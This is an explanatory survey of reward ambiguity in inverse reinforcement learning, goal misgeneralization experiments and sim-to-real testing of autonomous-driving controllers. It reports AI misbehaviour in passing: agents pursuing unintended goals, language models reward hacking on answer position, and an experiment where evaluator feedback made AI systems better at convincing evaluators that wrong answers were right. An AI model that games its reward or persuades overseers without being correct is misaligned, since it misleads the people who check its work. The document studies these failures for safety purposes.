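Suppose drivers slow down whenever a child is near the road, and in every recording a school-zone lamp is also lit. The learner gives the child a weight w₁ and the lamp a weight w₂. Slowing down costs 4, which the learner can estimate from how rarely people slow down on an empty road. The reward for slowing down instead of driving on is then

w₁ × child + w₂ × lamp − 4

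where "child" and "lamp" are 1 if present or lit and 0 otherwise. In the maximum-entropy model, the probability of slowing down is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−reward). If drivers slowed down in 99.75% of the recorded encounters, the reward must be 6, so w₁ + w₂ = 10. The recordings determine this sum but not how it divides between child and lamp.

| Scene | Reward for slowing with weights (10, 0) | Reward for slowing with weights (2, 8) |
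|---|---|---|
| Child near, lamp lit (every recording) | 6, so the car slows | 6, so the car slows |
| Child near, lamp off | 6, so the car slows | −2, so the car drives on |
| No child, lamp lit | −4, so the car drives on | 4, so the car slows |

The fitting procedure can't distinguish between these weights. Child and lamp have the same count in every recording, so each correction changes both weights by the same amount. A learner that starts with child and lamp weights of (0, 0) ends at (5, 5), and one that starts at (0, 8) ends at (1, 9). A car using the second learner's weights would not slow down for a child beside an unlit lamp, although both learners were fitted to the same recordings.

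Greater fidelity doesn't help either. Engineers could render the child's face in perfect detail, connect the car's real computer, and drive the car towards a dummy on a proving ground. As long as the lamp is lit, both sets of weights predict the same behaviour, and the car passes at every stage. Thousands of passes would put a tight limit on the failure rate in such scenes, but the failure rate with the lamp off could still be close to 100%. A crude simulation of a child beside an unlit lamp would distinguish between the two sets of weights, provided the car can recognise both objects.

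An attentive engineer would probably notice the lamp. But a network that learns from camera images can use any regularity in them, including ones nobody has a name for, such as the shade of the road surface outside schools.

### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Separating the child from the lamp removes one ambiguity, but others remain. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the full set of rewards for which an observed policy is optimal. The set is large, and even includes a reward of zero everywhere, since every policy is optimal under that reward. As a heuristic, they suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. The maximum-entropy model excludes the all-zero reward, because that reward would predict random driving, but it still allows other rewards.

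Some of the remaining differences are harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied *potential shaping*, which changes the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ into

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and Φ gives each state an arbitrary number, with 0 for the end of the trip. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a car can drive from home to school by the main road or a back street. Let Φ be 5 at home, 10 on the main road and 20 in the back street. On the main road, shaping adds 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4 at the first step and −10 at the second, which discounting reduces to −9, for a total of −5. In the back street it adds 13 and then, after discounting, −18, which also totals −5. Shaping changes the total reward of every route from home by the same amount, so the best route stays the same. But an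 engineer who read the reward would find a bonus of 13 for turning into the back street, and might wrongly conclude that the car prefers back streets.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, shaping is the only change that preserves the best policy in every environment. In a single environment, many more changes to the reward leave behaviour the same. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) assumed a demonstrator who follows a version of the maximum-entropy model and a learner that knows the resulting policy exactly. They proved that the learner can still assign any long-term value to each state and find a reward that fits the policy. With 100 states and four actions in each, the reward has 400 numbers. The policy supplies three independent probabilities per state, or 300, so 100 numbers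 remain free.

An action can be attractive because of its immediate reward or because of where it leads, and behaviour reveals only the two combined. A driver who slows down before a junction may enjoy driving slowly there, or may want to reach the bend beyond it at low speed. If roadworks removed the bend, only a driver with the first motive would still have a reason to slow down.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extended this analysis to other kinds of data, including the human comparisons that developers use to train language models. If people compare short fragments of behaviour, unlimited data determine the reward for every possible step. Comparisons of whole episodes leave some shaping undetermined. Fallible judges can reveal more than perfect ones. A perfect judge shows only that A is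 better than B, while the share of fallible judges who choose A also shows by how much, provided their errors follow the assumed formula exactly.

Ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the observed behaviour lead to the same result in use. This is often true if the car stays in the environment where its developers learned the reward. Problems can arise when they learn a reward in a simulator and use it on the road. Suppose that braking at a certain bend in the simulator leads to a clean stop in 90% of cases and a skid in 10%. One candidate reward gives 10 for a clean stop and −90 for a skid, and another gives 0 for both. Both average 0, so they predict the same behaviour in the simulator. If the real car skids in 20% of cases, the first reward averages −10 and the second still averages 0. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for many kinds of data, the average reward for an action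 can take any value wherever the real dynamics differ from the simulated ones. Letting the reward depend only on the current state and action removes this ambiguity, but not the one that Cao and colleagues found.

### Choosing among the rewards that fit

A developer still has to deploy one policy. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods into three groups. Best-case methods use any reward that fits, with no guarantee that it is the right one. Worst-case methods choose the policy with the smallest loss under the candidate reward least favourable to it. Average-case methods weight the candidates and minimise the expected loss over them.

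Lazzati and Metelli prefer averaging, and derive a formula for the centre of a bounded set of candidate rewards, so that the car can plan with this single reward. They also show that it is hard to be neutral, because even giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others before anyone has seen a demonstration.

In the lamp example, let w₁ be anywhere from 0 to 10 with equal probability. Its average is 5, so slowing down beside an unlit lamp gains 5 − 4 = 1 on average, and the car slows. A worst-case method that must commit to one response also slows, because slowing down loses at most 4 and driving on could lose 6. If the penalty for slowing were 6 instead of 4, both methods would drive on, even though the recordings would contain no new information about children. Both methods are reasonable ways to act under uncertainty, but for a child beside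 the road it would be better to remove the uncertainty.

### Wrong reward, wrong policy or wrong example

A car that fails to slow down for a child beside an unlit lamp could have acquired this fault in different ways, each needing a different repair.

| What went wrong | In the lamp example | Would reading the reward reveal it? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner inferred the wrong reward | It settled on (2, 8), while the drivers cared about the child | Yes, if the reader knows what to expect | Demonstrations with the lamp off |
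| The reward is right, but the policy pursues something else | The reward is (10, 0), but the lamp was lit beside every child in training, and the policy learned to react to the lamp | No | Training with the lamp off |
| The demonstrators were wrong | The drivers themselves ignore children when the lamp is off | Only by comparison with a standard other than their driving | Better demonstrators, or a written requirement |

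*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a capable policy pursues something other than the reward it was trained on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which the goal that developers or users supply is a poor proxy for what they want.

If the demonstrators are wrong, more data make the learner more confident in a bad habit. The maximum-entropy model allows for occasional lapses, but if all drivers speed past unlit lamps, the model will represent speeding there as their preference. Human judgements can mislead a learner in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback from evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

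### Goal misgeneralization in experiments

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give the best-known demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. The reward was correct throughout, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

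A success rate alone can hide which objective an agent has learned. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the relocated coin only when it happened to be on its way. It still did so in 59% of levels, which could pass for partial success, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent probably did slightly better because it had learned to stay alive.

A little variety in training can prevent the fault, but there is no general rule for how much is enough. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) placed coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and their agent then found coins anywhere in the level. But in another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to find cheese in the corner of a maze kept using the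 location as a cue until the training mazes had cheese spread across quite a large area.

It is also hard to predict which cue a policy will adopt. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, generally found that shape mattered more than colour in their own mazes.

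Brown and Young's study is the most systematic so far. They trained 298 agents to reach a particular object, such as a red cross. Some agents then learned to reach a second object. The researchers tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. The training had not determined these choices, yet they were fairly consistent. Brown and Young then gave each object a single score per agent, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs they had held back. An agent outside its training conditions may therefore pursue an unintended goal quite steadily instead of behaving at random.

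Agents also continued to value features of their first object after learning to reach the second. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned less about the new feature. The lamp learner that started at (0, 8) shows why. It already valued the lamp, so it needed to add only 2 more to fit the data, and just 1 of that went to the child. Brown and Young model training in much the same way, using ten numbers in place of each agent's 4.8 million parameters. Their model, fitted to agents with one stage of training, also predicted the choices of agents with two stages. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the variation. All the agents had the same type of network and solved the same kind of maze, and each set-up was trained only once.

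Language models can make the same mistake. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training on questions whose correct answer was always in position A. Every training example was factually correct, but the models learned to choose position A. Further training without the pattern undid this, though unevenly.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals call for the same best behaviour in every training situation but conflict elsewhere, training can produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong goal and does very badly where they conflict. The proof shows that such an agent exists but not how likely ordinary training is to produce one, which is why experiments like Brown and Young's matter.

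### Requirements that do not depend on the objective

Engineers could reply that they don't need to know a car's objective as long as the car behaves acceptably. They can require it to approach any child near the road slowly enough to stop, whatever the lamp is doing. A test against this requirement can expose a wrong reward, a misgeneralized goal or a bad example without anyone inspecting the weights. The requirement also sets a pass mark, which the theory of goal misgeneralization lacks. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues' formal definition refers to "low reward" without defining what counts as low.

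For collisions and injuries, this reply is largely right, but it still depends on the choice of scenes, because a car with the weights (2, 8) meets the requirement whenever the engineers leave the lamp on. A safety layer that enforces the requirement during driving has an advantage because it also acts in scenes that nobody tested. The conventional planners that Hu and colleagues describe beneath learned ones can work this way, but only if the car detects the child.

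The reply is much weaker for requirements that nobody has written down. Hu and colleagues note that rule-based strategies cannot prepare for every situation. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) gives the example of a car that parks perfectly but boxes in its neighbours. The car meets every written requirement about parking, so under a standard that equates intended behaviour with specified behaviour, it does nothing wrong until somebody adds a rule about neighbours.

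### Scenes that separate the candidates

Another reply is to collect data that rule out the wrong rewards. Amin and colleagues proved that this can be quick if the learner chooses the situations. In the lamp example, even millions of recordings with the lamp on would not narrow the range of possible values for w₁. The learner could instead ask for demonstrations with the lamp off while varying the penalty for slowing down, perhaps by making the driver more or less late. If the driver slows when the penalty is 5, w₁ is at least 5. If the driver then doesn't slow at 7.5, w₁ is between 5 and 7.5. Each demonstration halves the range, so five reduce its width from 10 to about 0.3.

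Ordinary traffic offers no such choice. If circumstances determine the situations, Amin and colleagues can't guarantee that the learner will ever identify the reward. They can only limit how often it does markedly worse than the person would have done, assuming that the person then demonstrates the right behaviour each time. For d features, with weights between −1 and 1 and a tolerated loss of ε, the limit is

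2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d ÷ ε)

The worst case is 48 mistakes with two features and a tolerance of 0.1, and about 5,300 with 22 features, as in the taxi study. Most learners would probably make fewer. But on the road, one mistake could be a failure to slow down for a child, so it makes sense to ask the informative questions in a simulator.

Cao and colleagues show more generally that observing people with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments determines that reward up to a constant, which has no effect on behaviour. Staged testing does not normally provide such different environments, because engineers try to make each stage resemble the next as closely as possible, which is right for checking whether a braking distance carries over. To learn what drivers value, they would need to make the environments differ deliberately, for example by simulating a town where the lamps are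 broken or where slowing down early no longer saves time later.

Amin and colleagues assume that people demonstrate the best behaviour for their reward, so a driver who acts differently in a simulator would mislead the learner. The learner also can't test a relevant feature, such as the lamp, unless someone has listed it, though random variation may happen to switch the lamp off, just as random placement moved the coin in CoinRun. Inferring the reward correctly does not by itself prevent goal misgeneralization, because developers must also train the policy on the new scenes.

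### Comparing rewards and looking inside the policy

A third reply is to examine the reward or the policy directly. Before comparing two rewards, engineers have to remove differences that can't affect behaviour, such as shaping. In Amin and colleagues' setting, two rewards lead to the same behaviour in every task only if they differ by a constant. The researchers therefore set the reward of one reference state to zero in every candidate, so any remaining difference changes behaviour in some task.

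The result still depends on which scenes are compared. The rewards with weights (10, 0) and (2, 8) are identical over the recorded scenes, but differ by 8 when a child is beside an unlit lamp. If unlit lamps are rare, the average difference over realistic traffic would be close to zero, so the largest difference is more informative. Engineers who don't know the true reward can still fit several rewards from different starting points, search for the scenes where these differ most, and ask people what they would do there. But if all the fitted rewards share the same mistake, the search won't reveal it.

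Goal misgeneralization is a fault in the policy, so comparing rewards can't detect it, but reading the policy can if the policy is small. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a policy written as a decision tree, a series of simple questions that a person can follow. The policy had learned to cross a small grid to a goal without touching lava, and the goal and lava were always in the same place. The tree showed that it had learned to solve only this layout and had no general rule for reaching the goal. The researchers then created test grids in which the goal and the lava moved.

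Networks with millions of parameters are much harder to interpret, and an engineer may look at the wrong part. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent, the component that chose actions had learned to move right, while the component that estimated future reward had learned to assign high value to a location. An engineer who looked only at those estimates would have misjudged what the agent was going to do.

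The written reasoning of a language model has a similar weakness as evidence of its objective, because each step can be correct even when the objective is wrong. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reviews reward models that score each step of the reasoning. The evidence, mostly from mathematics, supports using them for steps that can be checked one at a time, but does not show that they detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

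Looking inside a policy is therefore most useful for deciding what to test. If an analysis suggests that the car responds to the lamp, engineers can place a dummy child beside an unlit lamp and see whether the car slows down.

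## Experiments on whether test results carry over between stages

Engineers who suspect that a car is reacting to a lamp instead of a child would probably stage the scene in a simulator first. The result is useful only if the real car would do the same. Researchers can check this by running the same test at several stages and comparing the results. A failure that occurs only in simulation is a false alarm, and one that occurs only in reality means the simulation gave false confidence.

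### One small car in four test modes

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) provide the most detailed comparison in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They built a simulated copy, or *digital twin*, of a small model car with a camera and a depth sensor, and tested both on indoor tracks with obstacles. Their 311 runs covered software-in-the-loop (SiL), vehicle-in-the-loop (ViL), mixed reality and fully real tests. In ViL, the real car received all its sensor data from the simulator, while in mixed reality it used its own camera images or depth readings with virtual obstacles added.

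The experiments tested two driving systems. The *end-to-end* controller was a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands. It learned by imitating 50 laps of real driving, so its objective was inferred from those laps. The *modular* system had no learned parts. It grouped depth readings into clusters to locate obstacles, then planned and followed a path around them.

The easier layout had its obstacles on straight sections, in clear view. The harder one had the first obstacle on a bend and the second just after it. A third scenario used another room, with a track and background that were not in the controller's training data. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane.

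| Failed runs | SiL | ViL | Mixed reality | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier layout, either system | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder layout, end-to-end | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder layout, modular | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room, end-to-end | 0 of 3 | no runs | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New room, modular | 0 of 3 | no runs | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

In the harder layout, SiL and ViL both gave false alarms about the end-to-end controller, which left the track while avoiding an obstacle in those tests but not on the real car. In the new room, SiL gave false confidence in the same controller. The real car left the track in every run, after 37% of the course on average. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the simulator's unchanging visuals did not reproduce how unfamiliar the real room looked.

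The simulator was therefore too strict in one room and too lenient in the other. A fixed safety margin can't correct an error that changes direction between rooms.

In real tests on the harder layout, the modular system collided twice and left the track twice. Mixed reality produced the same mix of failures, with collisions at the same obstacle. ViL produced one collision, at a different obstacle, and one departure, in a different place. ViL therefore reproduced none of the real failures, although a team that only counted failures might conclude that it had reproduced half of them.

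### Tracing the failures

To find out why the modular system failed, Lambertenghi and colleagues bypassed its obstacle detection and gave the planner the exact position of each obstacle. The real and simulated cars then each completed all 8 runs of the harder layout, and the distance between their paths fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. The planning and steering had been adequate, and the failures came from detecting obstacles in real depth data, a task that the simulator's cleaner readings had made too easy.

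The end-to-end controller has no separate detection step to bypass, so the evidence about its failures is less direct. Lambertenghi and colleagues compared images using a structural similarity index, on which identical images score 1. In scenes with obstacles, simulated images scored 0.21 against the real ones, and mixed-reality images scored 0.93. The network had learned from real images, so the simulated ones were unlike anything in its training data. These differences in sensor data make up the *perception gap*.

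The *actuation gap* is the difference in how the real and simulated cars respond to commands. Given the same recorded commands, the simulated car travelled 30% further than the real one. Its turning radius was 45% too small on left turns but only 14% too small on right turns, perhaps because its developers had calibrated it on right turns. In ViL the errors in distance and turning almost disappeared, as expected when the same physical car does the driving. Braking was less accurate in ViL, which overshot the real braking distance of 18 cm by 5 cm, while SiL fell short by only 2 cm.

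With so few runs, some of the differences in verdicts could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if both test modes had the same true failure rate. For 5 of 5 failures against 0 of 5, this probability is about 0.008, so the false alarm in the harder layout is unlikely to be due to chance. For 3 of 3 against 0 of 3 it is 0.1, so the evidence for false confidence in the new room is much weaker. The bypass experiment falls in between, at about 0.08 for 4 of 8 against 0 of 8. ViL's 2 failures in 8 runs are compatible with both the 0 in SiL and the 4 in reality.

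Matching counts are weak evidence too. A system that fails 4 of 8 runs could have a true failure rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%, so the rates in mixed reality and reality could still differ considerably. The matching collision sites are better evidence that the same weakness caused the collisions in both.

These probabilities also apply only to repeats of one layout, so they show little about other tracks. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that the car was small, the tracks simple and the simulator not fully photorealistic, which may have widened the gap. They expect similar problems with full-scale vehicles and industrial simulators, though of a different size.

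### More real parts without better verdicts

A later test stage does not always predict real-world results better than an earlier one. When the end-to-end controller was tested in the harder layout, the real car moved correctly in ViL, but the controller still failed every run, and its path was slightly further from the real-world path than in SiL (3.55 m compared with 3.25 m). The simulated images caused the failures, and ViL used the same images as SiL. Mixed reality supplied mostly real images, and the false alarm disappeared.

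Fidelity therefore has several dimensions, and which one matters depends on what the policy is sensitive to. A vehicle rig could be well worth its cost for testing a controller that receives exact obstacle positions and has to brake in time, but a team testing a camera-based controller could spend a lot of money on the same rig and get the same wrong verdict as before. Mixed reality has weaknesses too. When two virtual obstacles were 1.6 m ahead and towards the edges of the picture, their outlines overlapped poorly with those of the real obstacles.

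*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, found a similar view among engineers in industry, who thought that the fidelity of a simulation depends on its purpose. One participant pointed out that a model may behave differently after engineers convert and compress it to run on the car's computer. More realistic images would not reveal that problem, but a hardware test could.

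The pass criterion covered only collisions and lane departures, so even perfect agreement between the stages would not have exposed a bad example in the demonstrations. The demonstrations kept 0.8 m from obstacles, but a controller that had learned to keep only 0.2 m could also have passed in all four modes.

### Real steering on a simulated road

Replacing a simulated part with a real one can also make little difference. Lee and Kong (2025), in *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance*, trained a controller to recover a car whose rear tyres have lost grip and to steer it around obstacles. It learned from a written reward and 21 minutes of imperfect human driving. In software alone, it succeeded in 409 of 500 episodes (81.8%). Lee and Kong then had its commands turn a physical steering wheel and fed the measured angle back into the simulation. With the physical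 wheel, it succeeded in 391 of 500 (78.2%).

The difference of 3.6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about −1.4 to 8.6, so the hardware may have had no effect or may have raised the failure rate by almost 9 points. The overall rate could also understate the effect. In 87 of the 91 failures in software, obstacles blocked the car's path, so no action could have prevented a collision. If 87 of the hardware failures were also unavoidable, the avoidable failures rose from 4 to 22, although the random placement of obstacles could explain some of the increase.

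Simulated road friction had a much larger effect than the steering wheel. When Lee and Kong reduced friction by 20% in software, without retraining the controller, the success rate fell to 37% over 100 episodes. Increasing the car's yaw inertia (its resistance to turning) by 20% reduced the success rate to 69%.

The hardware result is therefore good evidence that the controller can work through a real steering interface, but not of how it would handle a real skid, because the tyres and the road were still simulated. Lee and Kong also name variations in tyre–road friction as part of the remaining gap.

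### A full-size car on a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compared safety verdicts between test stages for a full-size Lincoln running the open-source driving software Apollo. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating and how long the hesitation lasted. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% were unsafe.

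Fremont and colleagues then repeated seven cases on a test track with a pedestrian dummy on a moving platform. In 8 runs of cases that had been unsafe in simulation, the real car was unsafe 5 times and hit the dummy once. In 15 runs of cases that had been safe in simulation, it was unsafe once. The simulated verdicts predicted the track results clearly better than chance (Fisher's test, p ≈ 0.009), though this p-value is somewhat too low because the 23 runs repeated only seven cases. *SimVerity* (2026), which studies when success in simulation carries over to physical deployment, still describes such comparisons as the closest precedent for checking verdicts.

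However, finding failures is easier than showing that few remain. About 26 of the simulated cases were unsafe. If five in eight of them are also unsafe in reality, they account for about 16 real failures. The other 1,268 cases passed, but if only 1.3% of them are unsafe in reality, they account for about 16 more. Fifteen track runs can't distinguish 1.3% from zero, especially since Fremont and colleagues deliberately chose some cases close to the unsafe ones. Their simulation was a good guide to which tests to run on the track, but the results don't show how many dangerous cases it missed.

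In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) found with a scaled car that some failures of neural-network controllers appeared only in real conditions. Engineers therefore need to repeat some of the tests that a controller passed in simulation on the real vehicle. Stocco and colleagues recommend starting with those in which the network was least certain.

A single real run may not be enough to reach a verdict. In one of Fremont and colleagues' test cases, the car's smallest distance to the dummy ranged from 3.4 m to 14.4 m over five runs, compared with 4.8 m in simulation. Some of this variation may have come from starting the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. But the car's path also varied when the researchers repeated identical simulations, probably because of timing in or around the driving software. Engineers therefore need to repeat both the real and simulated runs before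 attributing a difference to the simulator.

Fremont and colleagues attributed four of the six unsafe runs on the track to planning rather than perception. In those runs, the car alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and trying to go first. Another unsafe run resulted from a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path. The sixth, a collision, followed a failure to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The small-car results are therefore no reason to assume that better images would fix most disagreements.

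### When simulators disagree

Track tests are slow. Fremont and colleagues' team of about eight people needed half a day to set up and another half day for around 25 runs. Comparing simulators with one another takes much less work. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) compared two industry-grade simulators by testing a pedestrian-detection system in both. As its title suggests, supposedly equivalent simulations can differ.

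Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, ran 592 scenarios in both a simple, fast simulator and a detailed one. The verdicts agreed in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios, so nearly all the agreement was on passes. Overall agreement is a poor measure when failures are rare. For example, a simulator that reported a pass on every test would have agreed with 98% of the verdicts in Fremont and colleagues' simulation.

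The difference was largest when another vehicle cut in. In 3,675 tests of this manoeuvre, a search using only the simple simulator found no failures that the detailed one confirmed. The same kind of search in the detailed simulator found 772 failures in 1,920 tests.

Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a scenario's parameters whether a simple simulator and a detailed one would agree. Their method uses the simple simulator when agreement is likely and the detailed one otherwise. In the same amount of time, it found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone. Choosing between the simulators at random also worked fairly well, since the method found only 17% to 22% more failures with the trained classifier than with random choice.

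The method is better at finding failures than at clearing scenarios as safe. The researchers took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator and reran them in the detailed one, where 20% failed for emergency braking and 16% for the second driving system. The detailed simulator was the reference throughout, so none of these figures measures agreement with a real car.

Another approach is to trust a failure only if several simulators reproduce it. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) uses three simulators with equivalent capabilities, and assumes that a failure in all three is a true defect. This removes failures caused by one simulator's peculiarities. But if no simulator models glare from a wet road, all three will miss a failure that glare causes. If only one models it, the rule would discard a real failure.

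### Which measurements predict a verdict

Many experiments compare something easier to measure than verdicts, such as images or paths, but these measurements don't always predict how well a system drives. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared models' scores on recorded frames with their driving scores in simulation. The average distance between the planned and recorded paths had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the driving score, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. One model, UniAD, had the smallest path error in its group but the second-worst driving score. A score from the NAVSIM benchmark, which checks plans for problems such as collisions, had a much stronger rank correlation with the driving score, 0.90 across eight models, although one model ranked third on it and fifth in driving.

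Luo and colleagues reported a close match between road and simulation in short events. Each simulation replayed two seconds of recorded driving and then let the policy drive for the next eight seconds. Errors had little time to accumulate, so claiming a similar match over a ten-minute drive would require separate evidence.

The wider literature has the same bias towards measurements that are easier to obtain. A 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues covered 235 studies, of which 107 compared sensor data or perception, 96 compared driving behaviour or paths, 37 compared vehicle dynamics, and 34 measured safety outcomes. Only 3 used all four kinds of measure, and only 8 reported pass/fail or disengagement rates. Most of the studies (179) tried to reduce the reality gap.

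To show that more realistic images make a test more trustworthy, a study must show that the images change how the car drives and that this changes whether it passes. The survey's data were not enough to determine how many studies had done this. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared collections of paired simulated and real runs that report all four combinations of pass and fail across simulation and reality, with separate figures for routine scenarios and those close to the pass mark.

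## Two learned controllers followed from simulation to a real vehicle

The experiments in the previous section compared paired tests of the same system. Development projects take a controller through the stages in order and use each result to decide what to test next. Two recent projects published enough figures to follow this process in detail. TreeIRL, a planner from the robotaxi company Motional, combines a written cost function with a reward inferred from human driving. G-Maneuver, a controller for a stunt turn, learned from a written objective, and researchers then tested it under conditions and against criteria not used in training.

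### How TreeIRL chooses a trajectory

*TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that controls a car's speed as it follows a lane, other vehicles and traffic lights. The first of its two stages is a *tree search* that looks up to eight seconds ahead in half-second steps. At each step, the search tries one of five values for the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), predicts where the car and the vehicle ahead would be, and adds up penalties that engineers wrote for discomfort, deviation from the speed limit, the distance to the vehicle ahead and collisions. The penalty for a collision is 10 times the square of the speed difference, and the penalty for jerk is 0.05 times its square. Hitting the vehicle ahead with a speed difference of 5 m/s adds 250, while the strongest jerk available, 2 m/s³, adds 0.2. After 400 rounds, the search passes 100 promising trajectories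 to the second stage.

A neural network then scores these trajectories, and the car follows the one with the highest score. The scores are the inferred reward, which the network learned from 1,360 hours of expert driving using the maximum-entropy method described earlier. In each training example, it learned to prefer the candidate closest to the human's driving, among those that would not have hit another road user.

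Motional's earlier planner, DriveIRL, has the same kind of network but no search. It generates candidates by a fixed procedure that takes little account of the traffic, so avoiding a collision depends mostly on the learned scores. Those scores also depend partly on choices engineers made by hand. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) reports that the original version collided in 0.1% of simulated runs. The collision rate rose to 5.5% when the researchers removed the time to collision from the network's hand-picked inputs, and to 3.6% when they let the network learn from candidates that might be unsafe.

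Tomov and colleagues also tested two variants that help separate the components' contributions. One drives the search's best trajectory without any learned scores. The other, DriveIRL-Safe, adds a rule-based filter to DriveIRL. According to Phan-Minh and colleagues, the filter simulates the car following a candidate trajectory for one second and then braking firmly while all other vehicles brake hard. It rejects the candidate if the simulated distance to the vehicle ahead falls below 1.5 m.

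### From light simulation to Las Vegas

The light simulations covered 7,051 scenarios of 20 seconds, rebuilt from recordings of human driving in Las Vegas. They tested only the planner, with simplified vehicle dynamics and other vehicles that repeated their recorded movements. TreeIRL and DriveIRL each collided in about 1% of all scenarios, but in the 134 where another vehicle cut in at short distance, TreeIRL collided in 19% and DriveIRL in 34%. Three of the seven planners did not advance past this stage, two because they collided too often and one because it often left the road.

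In the next stage, Motional's entire driving software ran with realistic vehicle dynamics in 717 simulations based on events that had been difficult for its cars. TreeIRL had 0.03 front collisions per simulation and DriveIRL had 0.05, or about 22 and 36 in total. The four remaining planners then drove on public roads in Las Vegas with a safety driver. The table gives event counts calculated from the published miles per event.

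| | DriveIRL | DriveIRL-Safe | Search alone | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front collisions per full-stack simulation | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Road miles | 64.3 | 87.9 | 115.8 | 268.4 |
| Safety takeovers | 45 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| Miles per safety takeover | 1.4 | 6.8 | 7.7 | 17.9 |
| Takeovers while following a vehicle | 25 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Takeovers after a cut-in | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Takeovers at traffic lights | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
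| Reports of driving too slowly | 11 | 31 | 0 | 2 |

Tomov and colleagues describe TreeIRL as about two orders of magnitude safer on the road than DriveIRL. For all safety takeovers, the improvement is a factor of 12.5, or about one order of magnitude. The larger figure fits only the takeovers while following a vehicle. DriveIRL had one such takeover every 2.6 miles and TreeIRL had none in 268, which suggests a factor of more than 100, but with so few miles the data support only a factor of at least 33 at 95% confidence. The three listed causes account for all of DriveIRL's takeovers but only 4 of TreeIRL's 15, so most of TreeIRL's takeovers fell outside the categories in which it did best.

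Driving 268 miles without a car-following takeover proves very little about absolute safety. By the zero-failure bound, it shows at 95% confidence only that such takeovers occur less than once in about 90 miles. California requires 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles at each permit phase, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). That is more than 186 times the 268 miles driven here.

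These results are not evidence about Motional's current cars either. Motional says it has rebuilt its software around what it calls large driving models. Broderick (2026) reports in *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* that the company now carries Uber customers without a safety driver. In *Put to the Test*, Motional lists safety reviews before the launch by Hyundai, Uber and the testing company TÜV SÜD, although Hyundai owns Motional and Uber is its business partner.

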